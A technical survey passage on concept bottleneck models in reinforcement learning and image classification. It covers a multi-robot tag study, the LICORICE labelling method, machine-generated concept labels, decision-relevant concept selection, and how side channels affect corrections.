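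The tree also depends on suitable concepts. If each question can use only one concept, a tree given the two heights separately needs many questions to approximate their difference. Adding the difference as a concept reduces this to one or two. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* includes relations between objects among its concepts.

Decision trees are hard to train jointly with a concept predictor, because a small change in a concept value usually leads to the same leaf and so gives the predictor no gradient. A common solution is to train a network head first and then fit a tree to its choices, although the tree may sometimes choose differently. Ye and colleagues point out that earlier work on trees and other rule-based policies assumed readable inputs or a policy specified in advance. For a game played from pixels, a concept predictor can supply readable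 inputs.

### Concept policy models in a game of tag

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tested joint training on teams of robots that play tag. One team attacks a goal and the other defends it, with two, three or five robots on each side. A robot can tag an opponent that is close and in front of it, which removes the opponent from the game. The defenders win if they tag every attacker or if time runs out.

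Only the defenders learned. The attackers followed one of three fixed strategies, chosen at random: sweeping along the left side, sweeping along the right side, or moving randomly. The observations were lists of positions, speeds, orientations and tagged robots, so the concept predictor did not have to interpret images. It had to predict five kinds of concept:

- **Range:** whether an attacker is close enough to tag and in front of the defender.
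- **Strategy:** which of the three strategies the attackers are following.
- **Target:** which attacker the defender should pursue. The label is the nearest attacker at first and changes only after a tag, so that a defender does not waver between two.
- **Orientation:** the angle to each attacker.
- **Position:** the distance to each attacker.

The loss was squared error for orientation and position, and focal loss for the other three. Focal loss is a version of log loss that gives less weight to cases the network already gets right, so rare cases count for more. The weight λ was 10.

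Zabounidis and colleagues also tested a residual layer of 23 to 78 unnamed units, whose values go to the policy head along with the concepts. They call policies with this layer "soft" and those without it "hard", a distinction unrelated to the one between hard and soft concepts. The soft policies had labels only for range, strategy and target, so the unnamed units had to supply the angles and distances.

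To stop the residual units from duplicating the concepts, the researchers applied whitening:

X′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (X − μ)

X holds the values of all concept and residual units for a batch of examples, μ their averages, and D and Λ the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Full whitening leaves no two units correlated, but the researchers used only two rounds of an approximate method because more tended to destabilise training. Even full whitening does not guarantee that the residual units contain no information about the concepts. For example, if an angle θ is distributed symmetrically around zero, θ and θ² are uncorrelated, but θ² still determines the size of the angle.

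The unconstrained policy had 128 unnamed units and no concept units. The table shows how often the defenders won. In the corrected games, a program replaced every wrong concept value at every step.

| Setting | Unconstrained | Concepts only | Concepts only, corrected | Concepts and residual | Concepts and residual, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% |
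| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% |

In simulation, the policies restricted to concepts won far more often than the unconstrained ones. Two of the concepts, orientation and position, account for most of this advantage. Policies that learned only those two won 80% of the games between teams of two and 72% of those between teams of three. Policies that learned only range, strategy and target, without a residual layer, won 23% and 27%, respectively.

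The unconstrained policy could have calculated the angles and distances from its observations but apparently did not learn to use them well. Much of the gain may therefore come from specifying which quantities matter. A comparison with a policy that received the angles and distances directly as inputs would have separated the benefit of those features from the benefit of the bottleneck.

Training was also more reliable without the residual layer. The win rate's standard deviation across training runs was between 1 and 4 percentage points for policies restricted to concepts. With a residual layer, it was 35 points for teams of two and 31 for teams of three, because some runs produced strong policies and others weak ones. These figures come from only two runs per setting. The researchers also kept the best version from each run because some policies got worse later in training, so the win rates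 don't reflect all of the instability.

In simulation, corrections produced only small gains, none of them statistically significant. They helped much more when the researchers transferred the policies to four small wheeled robots without further training. The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, and the policy restricted to concepts predicted the wrong target 92% of the time, up from 20% in simulation. It won 5 of 20 games without corrections and 19 of 20 with them. Correcting only orientation and position produced 16 wins.

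The policy with a residual layer won two games without corrections and none with them. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the change of robots introduced errors into its unnamed units, where nobody could correct them. The unconstrained policy won seven games by driving in circles and tagging constantly, whatever the attackers did.

The 19 wins show that the policy head still worked and the faults lay in the concept predictor. A person might not have achieved the same result, because the program had the true values at every step. In simulation, the researchers also set concepts to false values. The defenders moved left when the researchers fixed the strategy concept at "left", and tagged much more often when they fixed the range concept at "in range". The concepts influenced behaviour as their names suggest, although the researchers say this does not make the policy's decisions fully transparent.

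### What later work changed

Zabounidis and colleagues left open whether the method would work on images. Ye and colleagues adapted it to single agents that learn from pixels, in five environments that included Pong and Boxing. The jointly trained policies reached 97% to 100% of the return of policies trained on true concept values, and their concept predictors made almost no errors. Training took one to fifteen million concept labels per environment.

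The comparison shows that predicting the concepts from pixels barely reduced performance, but not how the choice of concepts affected performance, except in a game such as Pong, where the baseline already had the highest possible score. *Prism* (2026) compares a bottleneck with an ordinary PPO policy in the board game Go and finds no measurable difference, but its concepts have numbers such as C16 instead of descriptive names. Neither study reproduces the large advantage seen in the game of tag. A bottleneck can match an ordinary policy when its concepts are sufficient, but there is little reason to expect it to do better in general.

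Ye and colleagues also changed the critic, which in the tag game received the same concept and residual values as the policy head. Their critic uses features taken directly from the image, because the concepts may omit details that help predict the return. This does not bypass the bottleneck during play, because the critic is used only in training.

Other researchers have put the concept layer in different parts of the system. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds it into a method that learns action values, and represents each concept as a list of numbers instead of a single number. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) puts it in a world model, which is a network that predicts future observations and rewards. It also adds a penalty to the joint loss to push the concepts apart.

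### A recipe

The pseudocode below describes joint training with PPO. For sequential training, the designer trains g on L_C first, freezes it, and then runs the loop with L_RL alone. For independent training, the head receives c* instead of ĉ during training.

```
choose the concepts, a source of labels and a value for λ
initialise concept predictor g, policy head f and critic V

repeat until the return stops improving:
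    for each step of play:
        x  = current observation
        ĉ  = g(x)
        a  = action drawn from the probabilities f(ĉ)
        r  = reward after taking action a
        c* = true concept values for x
        store (x, a, r, c*)

    A    = discounted returns − predictions of V
    L_RL = PPO loss for f(g(x)), using A, + error of V
    L_C  = sum of the losses for each concept, comparing g(x) with c*
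    update f, g and V to reduce L_RL + λ · L_C

test return and concept accuracy on new games
```

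## Where do the labels come from?

The joint training recipe needs the true concept values at every step of play. In a game, a program can read them from the source code or the console's memory, so labeling takes almost no effort, and the jointly trained Pong policy of Ye and colleagues used ten million labels. A person who needed 30 seconds per frame would take more than 80,000 hours, or about 40 working years, to supply that many. Outside games, for example in driving, a program usually has no such memory to read.

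### Why labels for a policy go stale

People can label a classifier's images once, before training starts, but a policy generates its own images, and these change as it improves. In DoorKey, a small grid world, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. An untrained agent rarely gets through the door, so a concept predictor trained on its frames gets few examples of open doors. Once the agent learns to use the key, it keeps reaching situations that were rare in the predictor's training data, and the policy head then acts on wrong concept values just where it had begun to make progress.

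Using all the labels at the start therefore trains the predictor on the wrong frames. Labelling every frame throughout training is too expensive, and also wasteful because successive frames are nearly identical.

### The LICORICE algorithm

LICORICE, the method of Ye and colleagues, spreads a fixed budget of labels over the whole of training. One label covers all the concepts in one observation. For Pong, the budget is 5,000 labels, divided into five rounds of 1,000. Each round runs as follows:

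1. The current policy plays. The program keeps each frame with a probability of 0.1 until it has 4,000 unlabelled frames, so the kept frames are about ten steps apart on average.
2. Five separate concept predictors train on the labels collected so far.
3. The program measures how much the five disagree about each unlabelled frame and requests labels for the 200 frames with the most disagreement.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the round's 1,000 labels are spent.
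5. The policy's own concept predictor, g, trains on the labels from all rounds so far.
6. The program freezes g, and PPO trains the policy head on the reward alone. The improved policy then supplies the frames for the next round.

For a concept with a fixed set of possible values, the disagreement on state s is

α(s) = 1 − (size of the largest group of predictors that agree) / N

where N is the number of predictors. If three of the five put the ball at 130, one at 128 and one at 131, α is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For continuous concepts, the program uses the variance of the five predictions. Disagreement is an imperfect guide, because five predictors trained on the same labels can all make the same mistake, and the frame then looks as if it needs no label.

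As in sequential training, the reward cannot pull a unit away from its label, and the head can receive hard values.

In Pong and Boxing, a head trained through all the rounds could get stuck with behavior it learned in the early ones, so the researchers trained a second head from scratch in the last round. A penalty kept the second head's action probabilities close to the first's, so that it would visit frames similar to the labelled ones.

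### What the labels bought

Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE in five environments: PixelCartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; DynamicObstacles, where it crosses a small grid without touching two moving balls; DoorKey; Boxing; and Pong. They compared it with three simpler ways of using the same labelling budget: labelling the first frames the agent sees, labelling frames at random, and choosing frames by disagreement but only at the start of training. Each cell gives the return, as a percentage of the return of a policy trained on true concept values, followed by the concept error. The error is the share of wrong values, except in PixelCartPole, where it is the mean squared error.

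| Environment | Labels | First frames | Random frames | Disagreement at the start | LICORICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 23%; 0.10 | 34%; 0.07 | 36%; 0.10 | 100%; 0.02 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 46%; 46% | 89%; 27% | 76%; 39% | 99%; 5% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 79%; 1% | 98%; 2% | 99%; 0% | 99%; 0% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 87%; 32% | 96%; 14% | 83%; 20% | 100%; 5% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 98%; 54% | 94%; 60% | 94%; 57% | 100%; 24% |

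Joint training had reached similar returns with 2,000 to 13,000 times as many labels. The comparison with the simpler methods somewhat favours LICORICE, because the researchers raised each budget until LICORICE succeeded. But LICORICE also led at most of the smaller budgets they tried. The labels came from the games' code and memory, although the researchers describe them as perfect human annotation. Real annotators would make mistakes, which might require more labels.

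A high return doesn't guarantee accurate concepts. In Pong, LICORICE reached 99% of the maximum return with only 1,000 labels, but 65% of its concept values were wrong, so a person reading the bottleneck would see a wrong number more often than a right one. Many of these errors were probably near misses, since the Pong measure counts a position that is one pixel off as an error, while the Boxing measure allows five pixels. The head may also have learned to correct for consistent errors.

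Ye and colleagues then removed one part of the algorithm at a time, in every environment except Pong. Using one round instead of several, which let the labels go stale, cut the return in PixelCartPole from 100% to 53%. It hardly affected the return in the other three environments, although the concept error rose from 5% to 9% in DoorKey and from 5% to 14% in Boxing.

In DoorKey, keeping every frame instead of about one in ten made the labelled frames much more alike and lowered the return from 99% to 78%. Without selection by disagreement, the return fell to 82% in DoorKey and to 58% in DynamicObstacles. The DynamicObstacles figure is hard to interpret because the return varied enormously between the five runs while the concept error stayed at zero, so some runs may have failed for reasons unrelated to the labels.

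### A vision-language model as the labeller

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the game code. GPT-4o is a vision-language model from OpenAI, which means it takes pictures and text as input and can answer questions about what a picture shows. Ye and colleagues gave it the frames and a written description of each concept. The table shows the results at the largest budgets.

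| Environment | Error of GPT-4o's labels | Error of the trained predictor | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6% |
| DoorKey | 30% | 31% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 13% | 13% | 88% |
| Boxing | 79% | 98% | 22% |
| Pong | 87% | 71% | 13% |

In the first three environments, the predictor was about as inaccurate as its labeller. More labels did not always help. In DynamicObstacles, the return was 93% with 200 GPT-4o labels and 88% with 300, although the difference is within the variation between runs.

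GPT-4o had particular trouble with exact positions and with motion. It got the ball's position in Pong wrong in at least 98% of frames. In DoorKey, it was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open, where random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. In PixelCartPole, its squared error for the pole's angle was 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1. The angle only ranges from −0.21 to 0.21, so this is nearly half the distance from upright to the limit.

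The 71% error in Pong is close to the 65% that LICORICE had with 1,000 labels from the game, yet the return was 13% with the first and 99% with the second. GPT-4o's mistakes were probably much larger, which the error rate doesn't show because it only counts how many values are wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have overtaken it, so its error rates may no longer be typical.

### Expert labels against machine labels

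For classifiers, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared concept layers trained on expert labels with layers trained on machine labels. They used three collections of images:

- Shapes3d contains computer-drawn objects. The network has to detect a red pill-shaped object using 42 concepts, such as the colour of the wall.
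- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The network predicts gender from 39 concepts, such as "eyeglasses".
- CUB is the bird collection that Koh and colleagues used, with the same 112 concepts.

Every method used the experts' list of concepts, so differences in vocabulary could not affect the results. The machine labels came from LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around things described in words, and CLIP, which scores how well a text fits a picture.

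The labels varied greatly in quality. On the birds, 97% of the concepts that Grounding DINO reported were present, and it found 90% of all the concepts present. On Shapes3d, the figures were 18% and 64%. Debole and colleagues suspect that computer-drawn scenes differ too much from the photographs these models learned from.

The next table gives two scores for the trained networks, both with a maximum of 1. The F1 score measures performance on the task and penalises both misses and false alarms. The area under the ROC curve measures performance on the concepts, specifically how reliably a unit ranks pictures with the concept above pictures without it.

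| Source of concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.99; 0.99 | 0.95; 0.75 | 0.69; 0.91 |
| LLaVA | 0.54; 0.17 | 0.95; 0.51 | 0.66; 0.43 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52; 0.24 | 0.98; 0.32 | 0.60; 0.79 |
| CLIP | 0.96; 0.31 | 0.99; 0.41 | 0.68; 0.25 |

With CLIP's labels, the networks did about as well on the task as with expert labels, but their concepts were far worse, which task accuracy alone would not show. The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because those networks used the same kind of image encoder, while the others often used a different one. Replacing experts with LLaVA lowered the concept score on all three collections.

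The absolute concept scores may be unreliable. The first paper gives 0.31 for the CLIP-trained network on Shapes3d, and a value below 0.5 would normally mean that a unit ranks pictures worse than chance. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives 0.72. Expert labels score higher in both papers.

Debole and colleagues also tested for leakage. They ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer, then trained one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the predicted values. If the classifier trained on predicted values is more accurate, those values contain information that the named concepts do not. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on CelebA was 0.41 with expert labels, 0.53 with CLIP's, 0.92 with Grounding DINO's and 0.99 with LLaVA's. On the birds, it was 0.10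 with expert labels and at most 0.02 with machine labels, though the researchers warn that a network with poor task accuracy also tends to score low on leakage. Expert labels made concepts more accurate and better separated from one another, but did not stop leakage.

### Taking the names from a model as well

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed people from both steps. A language model, GPT-3, proposes the concepts, and CLIP supplies the scores. CLIP has an image encoder E_I and a text encoder E_T, which each output a list of numbers, and the score of concept t for picture x is the product

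E_I(x) · E_T(t)

For each class, the researchers asked GPT-3 for the features most important for recognising it, things often seen around it and broader categories it belongs to. A program deleted names that were too long, were too similar to another name or to a class, or never received a high CLIP score on the training pictures. It then trained one unit per remaining name to follow CLIP's scores across the training pictures, and dropped units whose similarity to those scores was below 0.45 (the maximum is 1). The final layer is a weighted sum with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

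The network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, used 4,505 concepts and identified 72% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 76% for a standard network. Training took less than a day on one graphics processor. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* describes itself as the first work to build a concept bottleneck at this scale, where labelling by hand would have been impractical. *AnyBottle* (2026) objects that such large sets of concepts are harder to inspect.

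The 0.45 cut-off checks whether a unit agrees with CLIP, but no step in the procedure checks whether CLIP is right about the picture. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing CLIP's scores for expert-written concepts with human labels. On the birds, a classifier built on the scores named 76% of the species correctly, but concept accuracy was only 24%. The concept measure is presumably stricter than a count of correct yes-or-no answers, because most of these concepts are absent from any one bird and a constant "no" would score above 24% on such a count. CLIP tended to assign the bird's main colour to other parts of its body, so a unit called "black wing" may respond to a mostly black bird whose wings are another colour.

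Some names describe properties that a picture can't show. Debole and colleagues found "Loud, rasping voice" and "A Mohs hardness of 10" in vocabularies that language models had written for the bird photographs, and both had passed the filters. A unit with such a name still produces a value for every photograph, and the classifier can use that value.

High task accuracy does not show that the names fit either. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved this for a layer whose units are random weighted sums of the d features that a pretrained network computes. Let w be the weights of a linear classifier that uses those features directly, and λ_max the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. With k random units, the best weighted sum of the units reproduces that classifier's output with an expected squared error of at most

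λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

Once there are as many random units as features, the final layer can undo the mixing, as the decoder with weights W R⁻¹ could for a mixed code. Units with arbitrary names can then match a linear classifier without a bottleneck. The proof assumes the final layer can use every unit, so a limit of about 30 units per class leaves it less freedom to undo the mixing. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks at the same small number of concepts per decision, such as five.

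They also replaced CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, which counts a concept as present only if it can locate it in the picture. This removes many concepts that can't be seen, although Debole and colleagues still found "A loud caw" in the resulting vocabulary. The Shapes3d results show that a detector can also produce poor labels when the images look unfamiliar.

GPT-3's prompts are harder to use for policies, because they start from class names such as "lemon", and a policy has only actions such as "up". *GRAIL* (2026) keeps a human list of concepts but has language models write the functions that define them, such as what "left" means in a particular game. *CDE* (2025) uses a vision-language model's output as a noisy training signal, so the policy does not have to act directly on labels that may be wrong.

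### Adding a few human labels

A small number of human labels can recover much of the lost accuracy. Selvaraj and colleagues trained an extra layer on top of CLIP with a few labelled pictures per class. Concept accuracy on the birds rose from 24% to 64%, and species accuracy from 76% to 81%.

In their follow-up, Debole and colleagues used 340 human-labelled pictures per collection. They discarded CLIP's scores and kept only its image encoder, which places similar pictures close together. They then spread the human labels to the remaining pictures with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a value from nearby known examples and measures how uncertain that estimate is. On Shapes3d, where 340 pictures are 0.7% of the training set, the F1 score for concepts was 0.91. The best method that relied on machine labels scored 0.57, and an ordinary concept bottleneck trained on the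 same number of human labels scored 0.77.

The number of labels is similar to LICORICE's budgets for the three simpler environments. But Debole and colleagues worked with fixed collections of pictures, and a policy trained this way would still need new labels as its behaviour changed.

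## Which features does the vocabulary need, and what does a missing one cost?

Every concept in the vocabulary needs labels and a predictor, and each one makes the policy's decisions take longer to read, so a designer wants to leave out whatever the policy can do without. In Pong, the designer can leave out the background colour, because it doesn't affect the best move, but has to keep the ball's height. Without the height, the policy head receives the same values whether the ball is above or below the paddle.

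In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang define a concept as decision-relevant if removing it would merge states that need different actions. Two states merge when they have the same value for every concept in the vocabulary, so the policy head must treat them alike.

### Abstraction error and the bound

Some wrong actions cost far more than others, so the researchers also measure how different two states are. The distance between them is the largest gap in their action values:

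D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε is the largest such distance among all the pairs of states that a vocabulary merges. It limits how much return the vocabulary can cost:

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

V*(s) is the return of the best possible policy from state s, and V_c(s) is the return of the best policy that uses only the concepts. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman proved the underlying theorem in 2016 for any method of merging states. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because errors build up in the long-run values that the policy assigns to merged states, and again over the many moves it makes using those values.

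The researchers illustrate the criterion with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay. It gets a reward of 1 for each step from state 1 or 3 and nothing for a step from state 2 or 4. The vocabulary has room for one concept, either "even" or "divisible by three". Only state 3 is divisible by three.

A discount factor of 0.9 reproduces the returns they report. The best policy stays in state 1 or 3 for ever and earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From state 2 or 4 it first has to move, so it earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. The average over the four starting states is 9.5. The action values are:

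| State | Stay | Move left or right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 or 4 | 8.1 | 9 |

The concept "even" merges state 1 with state 3 and state 2 with state 4. The merged states have identical action values, so ε is 0 and the policy still averages 9.5.

The concept "divisible by three" merges states 1, 2 and 4. States 1 and 2 differ most in the value of staying, so ε = 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. The policy must take the same action in all three states. If it stayed, it would never leave the unrewarded states 2 and 4, so it does better to move right until it reaches state 3. From state 1 it then earns 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1 instead of 10. From state 4 it earns 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 instead of 9, and from states 2 and 3 it loses nothing. The average is 9.07, which rounds to 9.1.

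The true loss is therefore at most 0.9 in any state, while the bound allows a loss of 2 × 1.9 / 0.1² = 380. No policy in this ring can earn more than 10, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss. At γ = 0.99, the bound would be 20,000 times ε.

Although this bound is loose, it guarantees that the vocabulary does not reduce the return when ε is exactly 0. Otherwise, the designer can still minimise ε without training a policy for every possible vocabulary, of which there are about 7.7 billion when choosing 11 concepts from 44. But a lower ε does not guarantee a higher return, because one badly matched pair of states determines ε even if the policy almost never visits them. The measure can also be too strict. If two states have action values of (5, 4) and (1, 0), their distance is 4, yet the same action is best in both.

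### Selecting the concepts

Finding the best vocabulary is what computer scientists call NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Raman and colleagues propose decision-relevant selection (DRS), which works as follows:

1. An ordinary policy without concepts learns the task, and a separate network learns the action values.
2. The policy plays for 200,000 steps, and the program groups states that agree on every candidate concept. In Pong, 228 candidates produced only 1,951 groups.
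3. For every pair of groups, the program computes the distance D.
4. A solver picks k concepts so that the sum of D over all merged pairs is as small as possible. It must also separate at least 75% of the pairs that need different actions. If that is impossible, the program lowers the requirement by five percentage points at a time.

The researchers prove that their method finds the vocabulary with the lowest ε, but the proof relies on a rule that they dropped in the experiments. Under this rule, the solver may count a pair as separated only if it also separates every pair with a larger distance. They found the rule too strict, and it lowered the reward in the pole-balancing task CartPole. Without the rule, the solver chooses a vocabulary that merges one pair with a distance of 5 (sum 5, ε = 5) over one that merges ten pairs with distances of 1 (sum 10, ε = 1).

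The candidates were yes-or-no statements such as "the ball's horizontal speed is below −1", and DRS chose a quarter of them. The researchers compared it with three alternatives: choosing concepts at random, choosing those that vary most, and ranking them by how well each one alone accounts for differences in action values. The table shows how much higher the reward was with DRS than with the best alternative, averaged over six runs. In the glucose task, the policy chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the reward penalises blood sugar that is too high or too low.

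| Environment | Lead with true concept values | Lead after correcting half of the predicted values |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid (key and door) | 28% | 87% |
| Pong | None | 4% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Glucose control | 44% | Not tested |

In MiniGrid, DRS kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces. The alternatives based on variation and on single concepts missed these. In Pong, DRS performed poorly with true concept values but was among the best methods with predicted ones. The researchers suggest that the concepts it selects are more robust to uncertainty, but this does not explain its poor performance with true values. Selecting concepts by action values can evidently miss a good vocabulary even when every concept value is correct.

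With predicted values, the accuracy of the predictors matters as much as the choice of concepts. Suppose two states differ in one concept and the predictor is right with probability δ, independently in each state. It gives them different values if it is right about both or wrong about both, which has probability

δ² + (1 − δ)²

If a concept distinguishes two states and prediction errors are independent, a predictor with 95% accuracy gives the states different values with probability 0.905. At 85% accuracy, the probability is 0.745. With two such concepts, each predicted with 95% accuracy, the probability that at least one separates the states rises to 0.991. A variant called DRS-log accounts for these probabilities and so favours some redundancy. No method can protect against the worst case, because even very accurate predictors can make their few mistakes on the states that most need separating.

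In CartPole, a policy using three concepts with 95% accurate predictors earned a reward of 77 on a scale from 0 to 100. With only two concepts, the reward never exceeded 38, and with 85% accuracy it never exceeded 43. In MiniGrid, 95% accuracy was enough for a reward of 93, but in Pong and glucose control it was not enough for a nearly optimal reward. In MiniGrid's training curves, better predictors mainly sped up learning, while more concepts raised the policy's final reward.

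The last column of the table compares methods after an intervention, so it does not show how much the intervention helped. In CartPole, correcting half of the values raised DRS's own reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. Its lead was already at least 58% before any correction. In the other three environments, the researchers had also cut training short to leave more mistakes to correct.

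They also tested the method on the bird photographs, where Koh and colleagues had kept 112 of 312 attributes. DRS chose the same 112, and with only 80 it came within 0.6% of their performance. Choosing the attributes that vary most also selected the same 112, so this test does not show that DRS is better than a much simpler rule.

### What a short list costs

DRS can choose only from the candidates it is given. If two states need different actions but have the same value for every candidate, no selection can distinguish them. The resulting loss is easiest to measure in classifiers, because researchers can delete concepts from a complete list. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut the 112 bird concepts to 22, and the 85 concepts for animal photographs to 9. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that each network classified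 correctly.

| Network | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Bottleneck with 20 unnamed units | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Standard network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Weighted sum of true concept values | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

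The last row shows the accuracy a simple classifier can reach when given the correct concept values. On the animals, this accuracy and the hard bottleneck's both fell by 24 points, so the missing information can account for the whole loss. On the birds, the classifier's accuracy fell by 15 points and the bottleneck's by 22. The extra seven points were probably lost because a shorter list has fewer correct values to make up for a wrong one. The standard network uses no concept labels, so its four-point drop on the birds must have another cause, and small differences in the table may not mean much.

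### Adding concepts

Adding the missing concept can eliminate the loss while every decision still passes through named features. In the ring of four states, adding "even" to "divisible by three" reduces ε from 1.9 to 0. Action values can help a designer find the missing concept by identifying states that match on every candidate concept but need different actions. In a grid world, two such states might differ only in whether the agent holds the key.

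Somebody still has to name the concept and supply its labels. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete concept lists are normal, partly because people cannot foresee every concept a task will need.

Training can also search for the missing features itself. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) does this for teams of agents, by requiring the learned concepts c to contain enough information to rebuild the global state s. A decoder rebuilds the state from a smaller code z, which the network computes from c alone. The code therefore cannot hold more information about the state than the concepts do:

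I(s; c) ≥ I(s; z)

I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Reducing the reconstruction error raises a lower limit on I(s; z), and therefore on I(s; c). But like an autoencoder's code, features found this way have no names until a person interprets them.

### Side channels

A side channel, such as the residual layer in the game of tag, supplies the missing information without naming it. The head receives the unnamed units z along with the concepts, so the output is f(ĉ, z). In the table above, 20 unnamed units recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost with the short lists. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence in language models, with a large and lasting loss of capability when the researchers removed the unnamed part.

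A side channel removes the guarantee that the named values account for every decision. To measure how much this matters, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, run each network twice, the second time replacing the side channel's values with a distribution that does not depend on the picture, such as the average over the training set. The sidechannel independence score is the share of pictures for which the answer stays the same. They give a margin of 2 percentage points for a score of 60% measured on 1,000 pictures, but the inequality they cite gives about 4 at 95% confidence.

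Networks trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient (adding two handwritten digits). A network can use a side channel even when the concepts contain all the information it needs, because its head is too simple. For example, if the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true, no weighted sum of the two concepts can express the rule. A side channel can, by holding "A but not B" in one unit and "B but not A" in another. A designer who chooses a weighted sum to make the head readable may therefore cause the actual reasoning to happen in units that nobody can read.

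Debot and Marra reduce this reliance by training the network with a penalty for differences between its answers with and without the side channel. In a classifier that decides whether a face is young, the penalty shifted the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair", and accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. On the digits, networks with a more flexible head could reach high accuracy without the side channel, while those with a weighted sum had to give up either accuracy or readability.

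Ideally, a network would use the side channel only where the concepts fall short. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* found roughly this pattern in pictures of clothing. The unnamed unit for trousers, which the concepts identify fully, hardly varied, while the units for shirts and T-shirts varied a lot. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) points out that researchers need incomplete vocabularies to test methods for keeping the side channel separate from the concepts. If the vocabulary is complete, the side channel has nothing useful to add, so they can't tell whether a method also destroys its usefulness.

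### Corrections when there is a side channel

A side channel can also make corrections ineffective. When Marcou and colleagues increased the number of unnamed units from 20 to 500, correcting the 22 bird concepts hardly changed the accuracy. An additional loss prevented this:

L_int = error(f(c*, z), y)

The loss penalises wrong answers that remain after every concept is set to its true value, so the head has to learn to use those values. With this loss, accuracy rose above 90% when the researchers corrected every concept, and the network with 500 unnamed units responded to corrections about as well as the one with 20.

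Their networks also update the side channel after a correction, using correlations learned in training. For one concept and one unnamed unit, the rule is

new z = old z + (covariance / variance of the concept) × change in the concept

All these values are logits. If the concept has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with the unnamed unit, correcting the concept from −1 to 2 raises the unit by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If the covariance is close to zero, the side channel barely changes.

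Espinosa Zarlenga tested L_int on a network with 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed units. The network classified 73% of the birds correctly, against 48% for a bottleneck without a side channel, and predicted the concepts about as well. He also compared the two networks' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 2.0 when he trained the larger network without L_int. He concludes that extra information need not make a network less interpretable by the usual measures. But the 25-point gain in accuracy depends on the 500 unnamed units, and we can't learn what they contribute by comparing the concept weights.

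The loss L_int covers only the case where someone corrects every concept, but people usually correct only a few. In Pong, suppose the concept predictor places the ball at 120 when it is really at 130, and a side channel has learned to add the missing 10. With the paddle at 135, the policy correctly moves down. If a person then corrects the 120 to 130, the side channel still adds 10, so the policy acts as if the ball were at 140 and wrongly moves up.

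Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that such harm can be arbitrarily large. Their example almost satisfies both conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for harmless extra information: the side channel holds everything relevant that the concepts lack, and information about each concept stays in that concept's own unit. Neither condition restricts what the head does when a person changes only one part of its input.

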